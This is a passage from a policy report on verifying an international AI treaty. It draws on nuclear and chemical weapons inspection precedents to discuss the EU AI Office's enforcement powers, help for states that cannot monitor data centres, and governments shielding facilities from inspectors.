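A dispute in 2004 tested this separation. Brazil was completing a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses spinning machines called centrifuges to increase the share of the uranium isotope that fuels reactors and bombs. The Brazilian authorities had put panels around the centrifuges to protect what they described as valuable national technology, but IAEA inspectors wanted a better view. Late that year the two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but the centrifuges would stay covered.

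The compromise was reasonable because an inspector can learn a good deal from what enters and leaves a centrifuge hall. A data centre is harder to inspect this way because its cables carry encrypted data, and tracing them does not reveal what the chips are computing. Inspectors could therefore accept covered servers only when counting chips.

A state can also use a regional body as an argument against further inspection. In a 2012 analysis, the Arms Control Association noted that neither Brazil nor Argentina had signed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider rights to look for undeclared nuclear activities. Brazil argued that mutual inspection already provided a higher level of assurance. This argument has some merit, since an Argentine expert may notice things about the Brazilian programme that an outsider would miss. But inspections by ABACC, the two countries' joint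 agency, mainly check declared material, so they do not replace a right to look elsewhere.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

Unlike most of the national institutes, which cannot compel anyone, the AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Office is part of the European Commission, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, an annotated copy of part of the Act, shows that the law treats the two as the same body.

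Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. According to the European Commission, the office used that year to receive information from developers and discuss how they assessed and reduced risks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

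The office also receives early notice of some training runs. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the illustrative threshold in the reference agreement. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. A cluster of 20,000 H100-class chips running at 40% of full speed would get there in about 15 days. If the developer claimed not to have known in advance, the notice could arrive four weeks into the run, though a developer that had planned a much larger run from the start could not credibly claim that.

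Once the office decides to evaluate a model, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. It may appoint outside experts after checking their links with developers. In urgent cases, it can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

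These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The early approach to enforcement was cautious. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, an official said the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Such dialogue could produce useful information, but an inspectorate would eventually need to see the office act against a developer that refused to talk.

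### The July 2026 amendments and the national authorities

Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment widened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot rather than the models underneath.

| Subject | Main supervisor | Power to enter premises |
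|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | No general power, but access for an evaluation can include hosting infrastructure |
| AI systems whose maker also developed the model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office, with exceptions | Yes |
| Most other AI systems | National authorities | Yes |

The exceptions include critical infrastructure, products under other EU safety laws, and some systems for police, border agencies, banks and courts. Where the office has power to enter, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help them, with police if necessary. A company that keeps inspectors out can also face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or nearly €7 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €50 billion.

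Some countries require a judge's permission for such an inspection. The judge can check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. An AI treaty should copy this rule, because it protects companies from abuse without letting a local court decide what an international inspectorate needs to know.

The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The EU attributed the postponement partly to the late establishment of national authorities, which member states were supposed to designate by 2 August 2025. The regulation gives no count of the states that had done so. But the lateness was serious enough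 for the EU to change its timetable, even though its members are mostly rich countries with experienced regulators.

The AI Office has staffing problems too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain called the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office would need more people than that to count chips and check training logs for an inspectorate.

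The Act leaves a larger gap for military AI because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company. The July amendments changed other parts of the article on scope but kept this exclusion. A commercial model with some military customers can still fall under the Act, but a system built only for a defence ministry does not.

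### Could the AI Office answer for 27 countries?

Suppose the company with 10,000 suspected extra chips is a French developer and its data centre is in Finland. If the AI Office represented both countries, it could compare the developer's figures with the data centre's without asking two national bodies to exchange them. It could also add up the computing used in a run that the developer had split between several EU countries. Estonia or Malta could rely on the office's specialists instead of competing with AI companies to hire their own.

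Euratom is a strong precedent for this, because the IAEA has accepted the regional body's accounts for decades while keeping its own right to verify them. The AI Office can also impose large fines and already deals with developers from outside Europe, because the AI Act applies to companies that sell models in the EU wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

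The EU AI Office's present powers depend on whether AI is offered on the EU market, whereas the reference agreement applies based on where the chips are. A company that trained a model in Finland and never offered it in the EU might have no obligations to the office. A Finnish cloud provider would not have to report 10,000 extra chips merely because it rented them to a developer. The office's strongest powers of entry concern finished AI systems, and it may use what it collects under them only for the purposes of the AI Act. Unless the law changes, it could find evidence of an undeclared training run and be unable to pass it on.

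Other governments might also object. The AI Act is meant to promote the use of AI as well as control it, so the office has a reason to be lenient with European companies. Other governments could also revive the Soviet complaint about Euratom, because 27 European governments would each have a vote in the inspectorate while all relying on one office for their declarations.

On balance, the AI Office could serve as the regional body if the EU gave it a separate legal mandate. The inspectorate, the EU and all 27 member states would be parties to an agreement modelled on Euratom's. Developers and cluster operators would report to the office, which would check and combine their declarations. National authorities would lead the host teams. The member states would remain responsible under the treaty, so the inspectorate could still hold them to account if the office made a mistake.

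The military exclusion could remain in a narrower form. Under the 1973 agreement, a state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits. It must tell the IAEA how much it is withdrawing but need not reveal classified details. Safeguards apply again when the material returns to peaceful use. France could similarly report that it had moved 5,000 chips to a defence site. The inspectorate would then know which chips it could no longer account for, although it would have to accept that they might be used to train a model.

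### Could the United States and China copy ABACC?

A body staffed by American and Chinese inspectors would follow the usual practice in two-party treaties. Each side would have experts who understood the other's technology and were eager to find violations, and no third country would learn either side's secrets. ABACC shows that such a body can begin with two countries and join a global system later.

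One objection to using Brazil and Argentina as a model is that they had already reconciled. A chronology in Nuclear Engineering International dates their reciprocal inspections to November 1990, after five years of declarations and visits. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and both governments had decided that the rivalry did them more harm than good. The United States and China still see each other as their main competitor, and neither has opened a data centre to the other's officials.

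Rival states may not need to reconcile before they inspect each other. American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile factories under the 1987 treaty while thousands of nuclear weapons remained aimed at both countries. The two governments shared an interest in keeping that bargain. Still, relations were improving quickly at the time, and an inspector outside a missile factory could not steal a missile, whereas an inspector who brought the wrong device into a data centre might be able to copy a model.

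Suspicion would also make inspections more expensive. Euratom and the IAEA saved work by letting one inspector do a job for both organisations. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a chip count made only by the other's inspector. They would probably need an inspector from each country for every important measurement, and equipment that both countries had examined in advance.

Enforcement is another weakness. ABACC's board has equal numbers from Argentina and Brazil and could deadlock, but the IAEA conducts its own checks. NTI notes that the IAEA would refer a violation by either country to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto action there, so a body that belonged only to them would have no higher authority to appeal to. Each government's main remedy would be to leave the agreement and resume whatever it had given up.

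A full copy of ABACC is therefore unlikely to work soon, but a small version might. The two governments could start with reciprocal visits to one commercial data centre in each country, using dummy models and making no finding on compliance. Their inspectors could practise counting chips, checking equipment and settling disputes about access before either side put a real model at risk.

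## Helping states that cannot monitor AI activity on their territory

The United States and China at least have experts they could send into each other's data centres. Other governments might want to carry out an AI agreement but be unable to tell an inspectorate what the computers on their territory are doing.

A government that cannot monitor AI activity on its territory may lack a law, staff, technical skill, or knowledge of what is there. The table shows how each gap would affect the earlier example of a company suspected of having 10,000 extra chips.

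| What the government lacks | What happens when the inspectorate asks about the extra chips |
|---|---|
| Law | Officials write to the company, which can refuse to answer |
| Staff | The inspectorate's letter waits because nobody has time to deal with it |
| Technical skill | The company sends its logs, but officials cannot tell whether they are plausible |
| Knowledge of the territory | Officials did not know that the data centre had AI chips |

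A government may have one of the things monitoring requires and lack the rest. Britain's AI Security Institute has the skill to assess a developer's records but no legal power to demand them. Kenya helped to found the international network of AI institutes in 2024 but still has no law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria's new authorities let OPCW inspectors in but lost track of gas cylinders that the inspectors wanted to examine. Training officials to read computer logs would achieve little in a country where companies can refuse to hand the logs over, so anyone offering help has to find out first what the government lacks.

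### What the OPCW offers

Most of the OPCW's help with legislation goes to states that have a draft but no finished law. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW commented on draft or existing laws from six states, checking each provision against the Convention, and answered questions from two others. It also held legislative review forums for Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe, where its staff and national officials went through the comments and agreed on what to do next.

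Drafting a law is often easier than persuading a parliament to pass it. In April 2025, officials from 23 African states without complete legislation acted out scenarios at a conference. The exercises showed why prosecutors need such a law and gave the officials practice in answering colleagues who consider it unnecessary.

The OPCW's Influential Visitors Programme brings decision makers to The Hague from countries that are close to passing a law. In July 2025 it hosted a group from the Marshall Islands that included three members of parliament, and the country adopted its law two months later. This is the clearest success of the year, although the law might have passed without the trip because the country was already in the final stages of adopting it.

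The OPCW also pairs experienced National Authorities with weaker ones. Officials discussed five new partnerships during the year, and three pairs exchanged visits: India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala. Malaysia then took on a larger teaching role. In *Statement by H.E. Dato’ Roseli Abdul, Permanent Representative of Malaysia*, Roseli Abdul (2026) announced a three-day course in April for South-East Asian states on preparing declarations and receiving industry inspections.

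These programmes can improve a country's laws and its officials' skills, but they do not give an overstretched ministry more staff. They also depend on governments responding, and only nine of the 27 states with no reported legislation answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update.

### Two states a year

The number of states with all the initial measures rose from 107 to 130 between 2013 and 2025, and at that pace the other 63 would finish in about 2058:

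(130 − 107) ÷ 12 years = 1.9 states a year

63 ÷ 1.9 = about 33 years

Even this may be optimistic. The number of members lacking some or all of the measures fell from 82 in 2013 to 63, or about 2.2% a year. If it kept falling at that rate, fewer states would finish each year as the group shrank, and about 30 would still have incomplete laws in 2058.

The help may be working even though states are passing laws slowly. Nobody knows how many states would have passed laws without it, and the OPCW's published totals do not compare states that received help with similar states that did not. The states still without laws may also be the hardest cases, with unstable governments or no chemical industry to make a law urgent.

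Counting only complete sets of measures also hides some progress. Between 2013 and 2025, the number of states with a full legal basis for regulations rose by 47, twice the increase in states with every initial measure. A country that fills four of its five gaps has improved its law but is not counted in the total of 130.

The total can also rise for reasons other than new laws. In the latest year, the OPCW moved two states, the Philippines and Samoa, into the complete group after considering their latest submissions and reviewing what it knew about their laws. Better information may therefore explain part of the increase.

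A fairer test would be to follow each country that received help and record whether it passed a law, whether officials used the law, and whether the country's declarations became more accurate. Walsh and colleagues recommend sustained help designed for each country's legal system. This is sensible, but three of the four people who prepared the statement work for VERTIC, which provides such help, and the statement includes no figures showing that sustained help works faster. VERTIC does not charge governments for drafting help, so its fees are not holding them back.

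### The IAEA's longer programmes

Nuclear inspectors depend heavily on national accounting systems, which record how much nuclear material a country has and where it is. Many of the authorities that run these systems have too little money, expertise or legal power. In 2020 the IAEA started COMPASS, a programme that helps a small number of countries over several years.

The pilot ran until March 2023 in Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA's *COMPASS*, a web page about the programme, counts 96 activities, or about 14 per country. A Malaysian nuclear official quoted there calls the programme a "game changer" and says it helped the country review its regulations, write technical guidelines and improve training.

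The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* reports that the seven countries adopted new laws, regulations or procedures as a result. This is a better record than the OPCW's totals suggest for chemical legislation, but the two are hard to compare because a government can change an office procedure much faster than a parliament can pass an act, and because the IAEA is judging its own programme. The agency plans a long-term evaluation of whether the improvements last.

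The current cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. An advisory mission first examines a country's laws, accounting, trade controls, information systems, inspections and staffing. The IAEA and the government then agree on a work plan with deadlines, and the IAEA finds up to three partner countries with suitable experience.

This preparation takes time. Bolivia's advisory mission was not complete until March 2025, 14 months after the cycle began. Half of the 16 activities in the first year were launch events and meetings with the four governments. The practical work included a mock inspection at Bangladesh's Rooppur nuclear power plant, which is probably the best exercise to copy for AI. Officials could visit a working data centre to practise counting chips and negotiating access before an international inspector arrived.

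COMPASS relies mainly on voluntary contributions, so its future depends on a few donors. Nine countries had paid into the current cycle by the time of the brief. One was Saudi Arabia, which had received help during the pilot.

The IAEA can also respond to a state it cannot properly check by saying so. Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of the usual safeguards procedures. The IAEA's board tightened the protocol's standard text in 2005, but some countries have kept the old version, and the IAEA now says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for them. An AI inspectorate could say the same about a country that was unable to monitor its data centres. This would let other governments know that nobody could vouch for the country, without accusing it of cheating.

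### Requests and offers under Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540 applies to every UN member, and many need help to carry it out. A Security Council committee publishes their requests and tries to match them with offers from other governments and organisations. UNICRI's *Matchmaking Overview* (2024) explains that states can ask for help with drafting laws, training customs officers, or buying detection equipment and software for handling licences.

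The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) counts 46 states and 20 organisations that have offered help, but only five new requests for it by mid-November 2025. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that runs a database of such offers, found in 2021 that formal requests were going unmatched although hundreds of assistance activities were available (*Assistance Support Initiative*).

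One reason is that governments often describe their needs too broadly. A donor cannot tell from a request for "help with export controls" whether to send a lawyer, a trainer or a scanner. The Stimson Center notes that the committee itself has identified this problem. The IAEA's advisory missions largely avoid it because outside experts help the government work out what it needs before anyone looks for a partner.

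The committee approved changes in November 2024 to match requests faster, but it has not published results showing whether they worked. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, reports that Security Council members called in March for the UN to fill vacancies in the committee's group of experts. A full review of the resolution is due in 2027.

Some of the more promising work happens slowly, within individual countries. Costa Rica, for example, is writing a national action plan with UN help. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended its second workshop in April 2026, eight months after the first. An AI authority would need similar meetings, because the energy ministry may know where the data centres are and customs may know how many chips arrived, but they may not have told the technology ministry.

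### Data centres without an inspecting body

Malaysia has become one of South-East Asia's main locations for data centres, many of them in Johor, next to Singapore. Its national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention inspects plants and collects data for declarations, and the country reports having all the initial measures for implementing the Convention. Malaysia has improved its nuclear accounting through COMPASS, an International Atomic Energy Agency programme, and has advised Sri Lanka on chemicals.

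Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips, but these permits do not let the government monitor how chips that stay in the country are used. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres, including their use of advanced chips. Malaysia was facing renewed scrutiny over whether companies were using the country to evade American chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

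A separate bill on AI governance might not fill the gap. The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026) reports that it would regulate AI systems and the companies that develop or deploy them. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that the digital minister has emphasised safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, and expects to present the bill early in 2027. The law might therefore not cover data centres that only rent out chips. If Malaysia joined the reference agreement, it would do better to put computation reports and inspectors' access in the data centre law.

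The Gulf states are planning even larger sites. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. That first stage could run about 200,000 H100-class chips, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the power each chip needs. At 40% of full speed, those chips would cross the reference agreement's illustrative threshold in about 15 days.

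Saudi Arabia is building data centres through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, provided they meet security and reporting requirements. American officials may therefore receive more regular information about some of these chips than any international body does.

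Both Gulf governments have AI agencies and can afford specialists, and both report having all the initial measures for chemicals. But neither appears to have a public law that requires companies to declare large training runs or admit international inspectors to check them. They therefore mainly need legislation and an office with a clear duty to enforce it. Money would be more useful to a poorer country about to receive its first large data centre.

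### What existing AI programmes provide

International programmes for building AI capacity mostly help countries use the technology. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund for AI, with a target of $3 billion, to give developing countries better access to skills, data and computing power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess research on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Both deal only with non-military AI and have no authority to inspect data centres.

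The fund could indirectly help with monitoring, because a country with more AI engineers has more people to recruit as inspectors. It could also make monitoring harder. If it helped pay for a large cluster in a country with no reporting law, the country would have more computation to monitor and still no way to monitor it. Donors could avoid this by paying for the reporting system along with the chips.

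The network of AI safety institutes can teach members such as Kenya how to test models, but not how to reconcile chip-hours or serve notice on a data centre.

Export control training comes closer to what inspectors would need. In March 2026 Japan and the Philippines held a forum for officials and companies that covered semiconductors and AI. A month earlier, India had trained more than 20 officials from nine countries, and the speakers included members of India's chemical National Authority. Such courses could add a session on tracking AI chips at little cost, but they would still not cover what happens after a chip is installed.

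### Choosing the right kind of help

Suppose a country with no AI authority is about to receive a data centre with 20,000 H100-class chips. A model law from the inspectorate would save its lawyers some work, and other countries could train its officials. But the trained officials might then leave for AI companies, which pay far more, so training is most useful for jobs that people are likely to stay in, such as customs, electricity regulation and leading a host team.

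Finding the site should be fairly easy. A cluster of this size uses about 20 megawatts, so the electricity company would know about it. The government could ask the company for a list of every customer using more than five megawatts and then ask those customers whether they have AI chips. The government would need a separate list of sites that generate their own power.

Neighbouring countries could share the scarcest specialists. Suppose six countries each have two large data centres, and a team of four inspects each centre twice a year. Each visit takes a week, including travel and the report. Six national teams would need 24 specialists, each spending only four weeks a year on visits. One shared team could make all 24 visits in 24 weeks, and a second could deal with emergencies, so eight specialists would be enough.

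Each country would still have to give the shared inspectors a legal right of entry and an official to accompany them. Governments have agreed to this under Euratom, but they needed a treaty. A simpler start would be a list of experts whom any of the six governments could borrow as technical advisers to its own host team.

Remote monitoring further reduces the need for staff, because the inspectorate could analyse a data centre's electricity readings and logs even if the government lacked the skill to do so. But somebody must install the equipment and visit the site when it stops working, and a company could falsely report a fault when it wants to avoid monitoring. The government therefore needs at least one official who can get into the building within a day or two.

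Cloud companies could provide much of the same information with less equipment. A large provider already records which customers use its chips and for how long, and it could produce the same report in every country. The delivery company DHL is a partial precedent. It operates in more than 220 countries and territories under central compliance policies, and screens its shipments, customers and suppliers against UN, American and European sanctions lists, as UNODA reports.

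This helps most where the local authority is weak, because the company's procedures do not depend on the skill of local officials. But DHL compares names with lists that governments write, while a cloud company would be reporting on its own business. The cloud company's home government could require it to report truthfully and punish it for lying. That arrangement would not cover a local operator with no foreign parent company, and a customer with something to hide might use one.

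Conditions on chip exports are the fastest way to get a law passed. A government that wants 20,000 chips has a strong reason to accept reporting and inspection before they arrive, and much less reason afterwards. A US programme already lets approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they accept reporting duties and on-site reviews.

However, these reports go to the US government, which can change the conditions whenever its policy changes. A treaty could instead require every exporting member to ask for a reporting and access law that is already in force, and for permission to send the results to the inspectorate. Buyers could still turn to a supplier outside the treaty or obtain smuggled chips. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have national export control laws, so chips that legally reached one of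 the other five might be easy to re-export.

In this example, the chip exporter should make delivery conditional on the law. The cloud company and the electricity supplier can then provide the first data, and borrowed experts can make the first visits. The country can train its own specialists later if it attracts enough data centres to keep them busy. Waiting for a full national institute would leave the cluster unmonitored for years.

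### When help looks like surveillance

A government may suspect that foreign experts who offer to find its data centres also want to spy on them. An adviser who maps large electricity users also learns about sites unrelated to AI, and a sensor installed to record chip-hours could also collect secrets. The countries receiving help would mostly be poorer than those providing it, so they might feel unable to refuse an intrusive condition.

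This fear has a precedent. The American press reported in 1999, citing US officials, that American intelligence services had used equipment installed for UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military during the 1990s. The inspections had a legitimate purpose, but the spying made it easier for Iraq to portray the inspectors as foreign agents.

Supporters of assistance can reply that the host government often knows least about AI activity on its territory. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia, the company already knows who rents the chips, and the US government can demand some of its records. Help that gives Malaysian officials the same information makes them less dependent on foreigners. A state that joins the reference agreement has also agreed to disclose its large training runs, so an adviser who helps count them reveals little that the state was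 entitled to hide.

That reply is convincing for legal drafting and for training in the host country's own offices, but weaker for remote sensors, because the country may be unable to check what they send abroad. The country should receive a copy of everything a sensor transmits, and experts from a country it trusts should be able to examine the hardware. If the sensor's maker refused, the government would be right to reject the sensor and ask for more frequent visits instead.

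It also matters which countries provide the help. In COMPASS, officials of the country receiving help approve the work plan, and the 18 partner countries include Russia and the United States. An AI programme with similarly broad membership would let a government avoid advisers from a country it feared, and would make it harder for one power to design the monitoring systems of a whole region.

Advisers will sometimes discover violations. If they had to report every undeclared cluster immediately, governments with incomplete records would be reluctant to invite them. But if they never reported them, a government could use the programme to learn which of its hidden sites were easiest to find. A reasonable compromise would be to give the government 30 days to correct its declaration before the advisers inform the inspectorate. The advisers would have to immediately report any undeclared training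 run still in progress, because a cluster of 200,000 chips could cross the threshold in 15 days.

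## When a government protects its own AI programme from inspection

It is reasonable to give a government thirty days to correct a declaration if it overlooked a data centre, but not if it is hiding one. Shielding means that a government uses its position between inspectors and a site to withhold evidence about whether it is complying with a treaty. The table applies this idea to the company that declared 20,000 chips and may have 30,000.

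| What the government does | What this is |
|---|---|
| It doesn't know about the extra chips and cannot find out | Incapacity |
| It covers customers' names but lets inspectors count the servers | Protection of secrets |
| It cites a national security law and refuses to admit inspectors | Lawful shielding |
| It declares 20,000 chips although it knows there are 30,000 | Deception |

"Lawful" here refers only to domestic law. The same refusal may still break the treaty.

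Inspectors can tell whether a government is protecting a secret or shielding a violation by whether it offers them another way to answer their question. Under managed access, the government must make every reasonable effort to provide such an alternative, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex forbids it to use managed access to conceal a violation.

Britain staged mock challenge inspections at its own government sites to find out how much it needed to conceal. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the main lesson John Walker, a Foreign Office official, drew from them was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Although these were exercises, and such trials have used teams of only about ten people, they suggest that a government that refuses all access to a site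 is usually protecting more than it needs to.

From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a government is unable to cooperate with an inspection or is shielding something from it. When 75 gas cylinders disappeared from a Syrian base before inspectors could examine them, officials may have lost track of them, or somebody may have got rid of them deliberately. The army command opened an investigation, and Syria has sent the OPCW its preliminary findings. That makes it less likely that the government was hiding the cylinders, but doesn't rule it out.

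### The American exemptions

The best-known example of a government lawfully shielding its facilities from inspection is the American act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility" in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The provision covers both routine and challenge inspections, and doesn't require the President to offer any other proof of compliance. The section just before it forbids anyone to wilfully obstruct an authorised inspection, so a plant manager who did so would break the law.

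The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions when it approved the Convention. Under condition 18, the President had to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. President Clinton sent Congress his certifications the next day, in a message reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The OPCW could therefore choose only laboratories in the United States to analyse American samples, which would make the results harder for other governments to believe.

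The American rule requiring a criminal warrant when an owner refuses a challenge inspection is easier to defend. A judge can issue the warrant only if there is probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and the government must show the judge the evidence that the accusing state supplied. The warrant requirement could delay or stop an inspection, but the verification annex allows for constitutional limits on searches. The judge who decides also has less reason than the President to protect a government programme.

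Critics attacked the exemptions before Congress had finished writing them into law. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, a 1998 article in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control researcher Amy Smithson pointed out that the United States had promised to accept challenge inspections anywhere on its territory. She predicted that other countries would use the same loopholes to resist American requests for inspections. She also argued that the treaty already protected secrets well enough for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry to have accepted it.

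*Still Rudderless* (1999), a later article by Smithson, reports the Clinton administration's defence. Some officials said the President's exemption was standard wording that would protect the country from frivolous requests. Others said it was harmless because no president would use it. To make up for the ban on sending samples abroad, officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory to analyse them in the United States.

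These arguments are not very convincing. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can already stop a frivolous inspection request within 12 hours. An exemption that nobody will use protects no secrets, but it still gives other governments an example to follow. The American laboratory would have needed the approval of OPCW members, many of whom had already voted to restrict the inspectors' equipment. Other governments would also have had little reason to trust its tests of American samples.

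A better defence is that the United States would not have joined the Convention without the exemptions. Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?*, describes them as part of a deal with Senate leaders to get the treaty ratified. The Convention would have been much weaker without the United States, so the exemptions may have been worth accepting. However, Congress did not pass the President's exemption until October 1998, 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty.

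Other countries followed the American example, at least on samples. Two governments told the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, that they would adopt the same ban. Tucker wrote in 2001 that India and Russia had begun to copy the American provisions. By 2007, according to Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, India and other members had given themselves a legal right to keep samples in the country. India's implementing act also lets its government refuse some inspections on national security grounds. India might have wanted these protections anyway, but the American precedent made them hard for Washington to criticise.

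Other governments copied American conduct as well as American law. At US weapons depots, officials resisted letting inspectors mark more than a few munitions in each storage building for sampling and tracking, and refused to let them weigh large containers of chemical agent. Smithson reports that Russia and South Korea then repeated the American arguments about sampling almost word for word, while India objected to weighing equipment.

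There is less evidence about the President's power to refuse an inspection, because no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2007.

The American case also shows that obstruction is weak evidence of guilt. US law already required the army to destroy its chemical weapons, and Smithson thought the country had nothing to hide. Yet in the treaty's first two years, inspectors consistently gave the United States the lowest of their three grades for cooperation.

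### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 27 chemical weapons production facilities. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27, and other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria had declared and shipped abroad. Anyone who looked only at the declaration would have concluded that the programme was gone.

OPCW staff noticed gaps in Syria's declaration almost at once. Between 2014 and May 2026 they raised 26 issues and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared, or that nobody has verified.

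In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah with sarin twice and chlorine once in March 2017. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Executive Council concluded that if Syria had used such weapons after supposedly giving them up, its declaration must have been incomplete. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest and correct its earlier statements, but Syria did neither. In April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote, to sit on the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW, though it remained bound by the treaty.

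Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities accepted all the OPCW's mandates, including the mandate to identify who had carried out chemical attacks. They let teams visit sites from March 2025 and interview people who had worked on the weapons. In early 2026 they handed over 37 sealed boxes of documents.

The OPCW now has information about more than 100 places that may have been part of the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. Laboratories found two chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels. In May 2026 a team in the coastal and central regions discovered dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. But Assad's government may have hidden less than the number of suspected sites suggests. The OPCW had visited more than 20 of them and thought at least four might have to be declared.

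On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. All 19 issues had still been open ten days earlier. Under the 2021 decision, Syria should have resolved them first, but in November 2025 the member states had allowed the council to take progress into account instead.

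This exception was reasonable because the original condition would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrecy. Abdulghany, who welcomes the decision, stresses that it does not change Syria's duties or the criminal responsibility for the attacks. Still, a government that had not changed might ask for the same flexibility.

Assad's officials failed to persuade the OPCW that their declaration was complete, but they kept it from finding out what was missing for more than a decade. Their concealment also left their successors with a difficult job. According to an OPCW assessment, the new authorities lack equipment, expertise and training, so Syria's problem is now partly that its government lacks the capacity to cooperate, rather than that it is hiding a programme.

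### Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate dealt with the inspectors, supplied their escorts and helped prepare Iraq's declarations. It did much the same work as a National Authority does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

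Until July 1995, Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. Inspectors visited a plant called Al Hakam, which had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin for weapons. Iraq presented it as a maker of animal feed.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Inspectors then received documents from his farm, which Smithson puts at about 500,000 pages. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the directorate's head, Hossam Amin, had written to one of Saddam's sons within days of the defection, telling him which secrets Kamel might reveal. The official responsible for cooperation with the inspectors therefore knew a good deal about what Iraq was hiding from them.

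Many of the directorate's escorts may have known much less. An intermediary can help a government hide things from inspectors even if most of its staff are honest, because those staff can show inspectors only what their superiors have told them about.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical weapons and concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared ones in 1991. Iraq's long record of concealment had helped convince other governments that the weapons still existed. If a government obstructs an inspection, an AI inspectorate should therefore report that it could not determine whether the government was hiding a forbidden training run.

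### Does the argument carry over to AI?

The case for expecting governments to shield their AI programmes has three premises:

1. Governments treat advanced AI as a strategic asset, so they have something to protect.
2. The national intermediary controls what inspectors see.
3. Inspectors have no other source that could expose what the intermediary leaves out.

If all three are true, inspectors will learn only what each government wants them to know.

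#### A strategic asset

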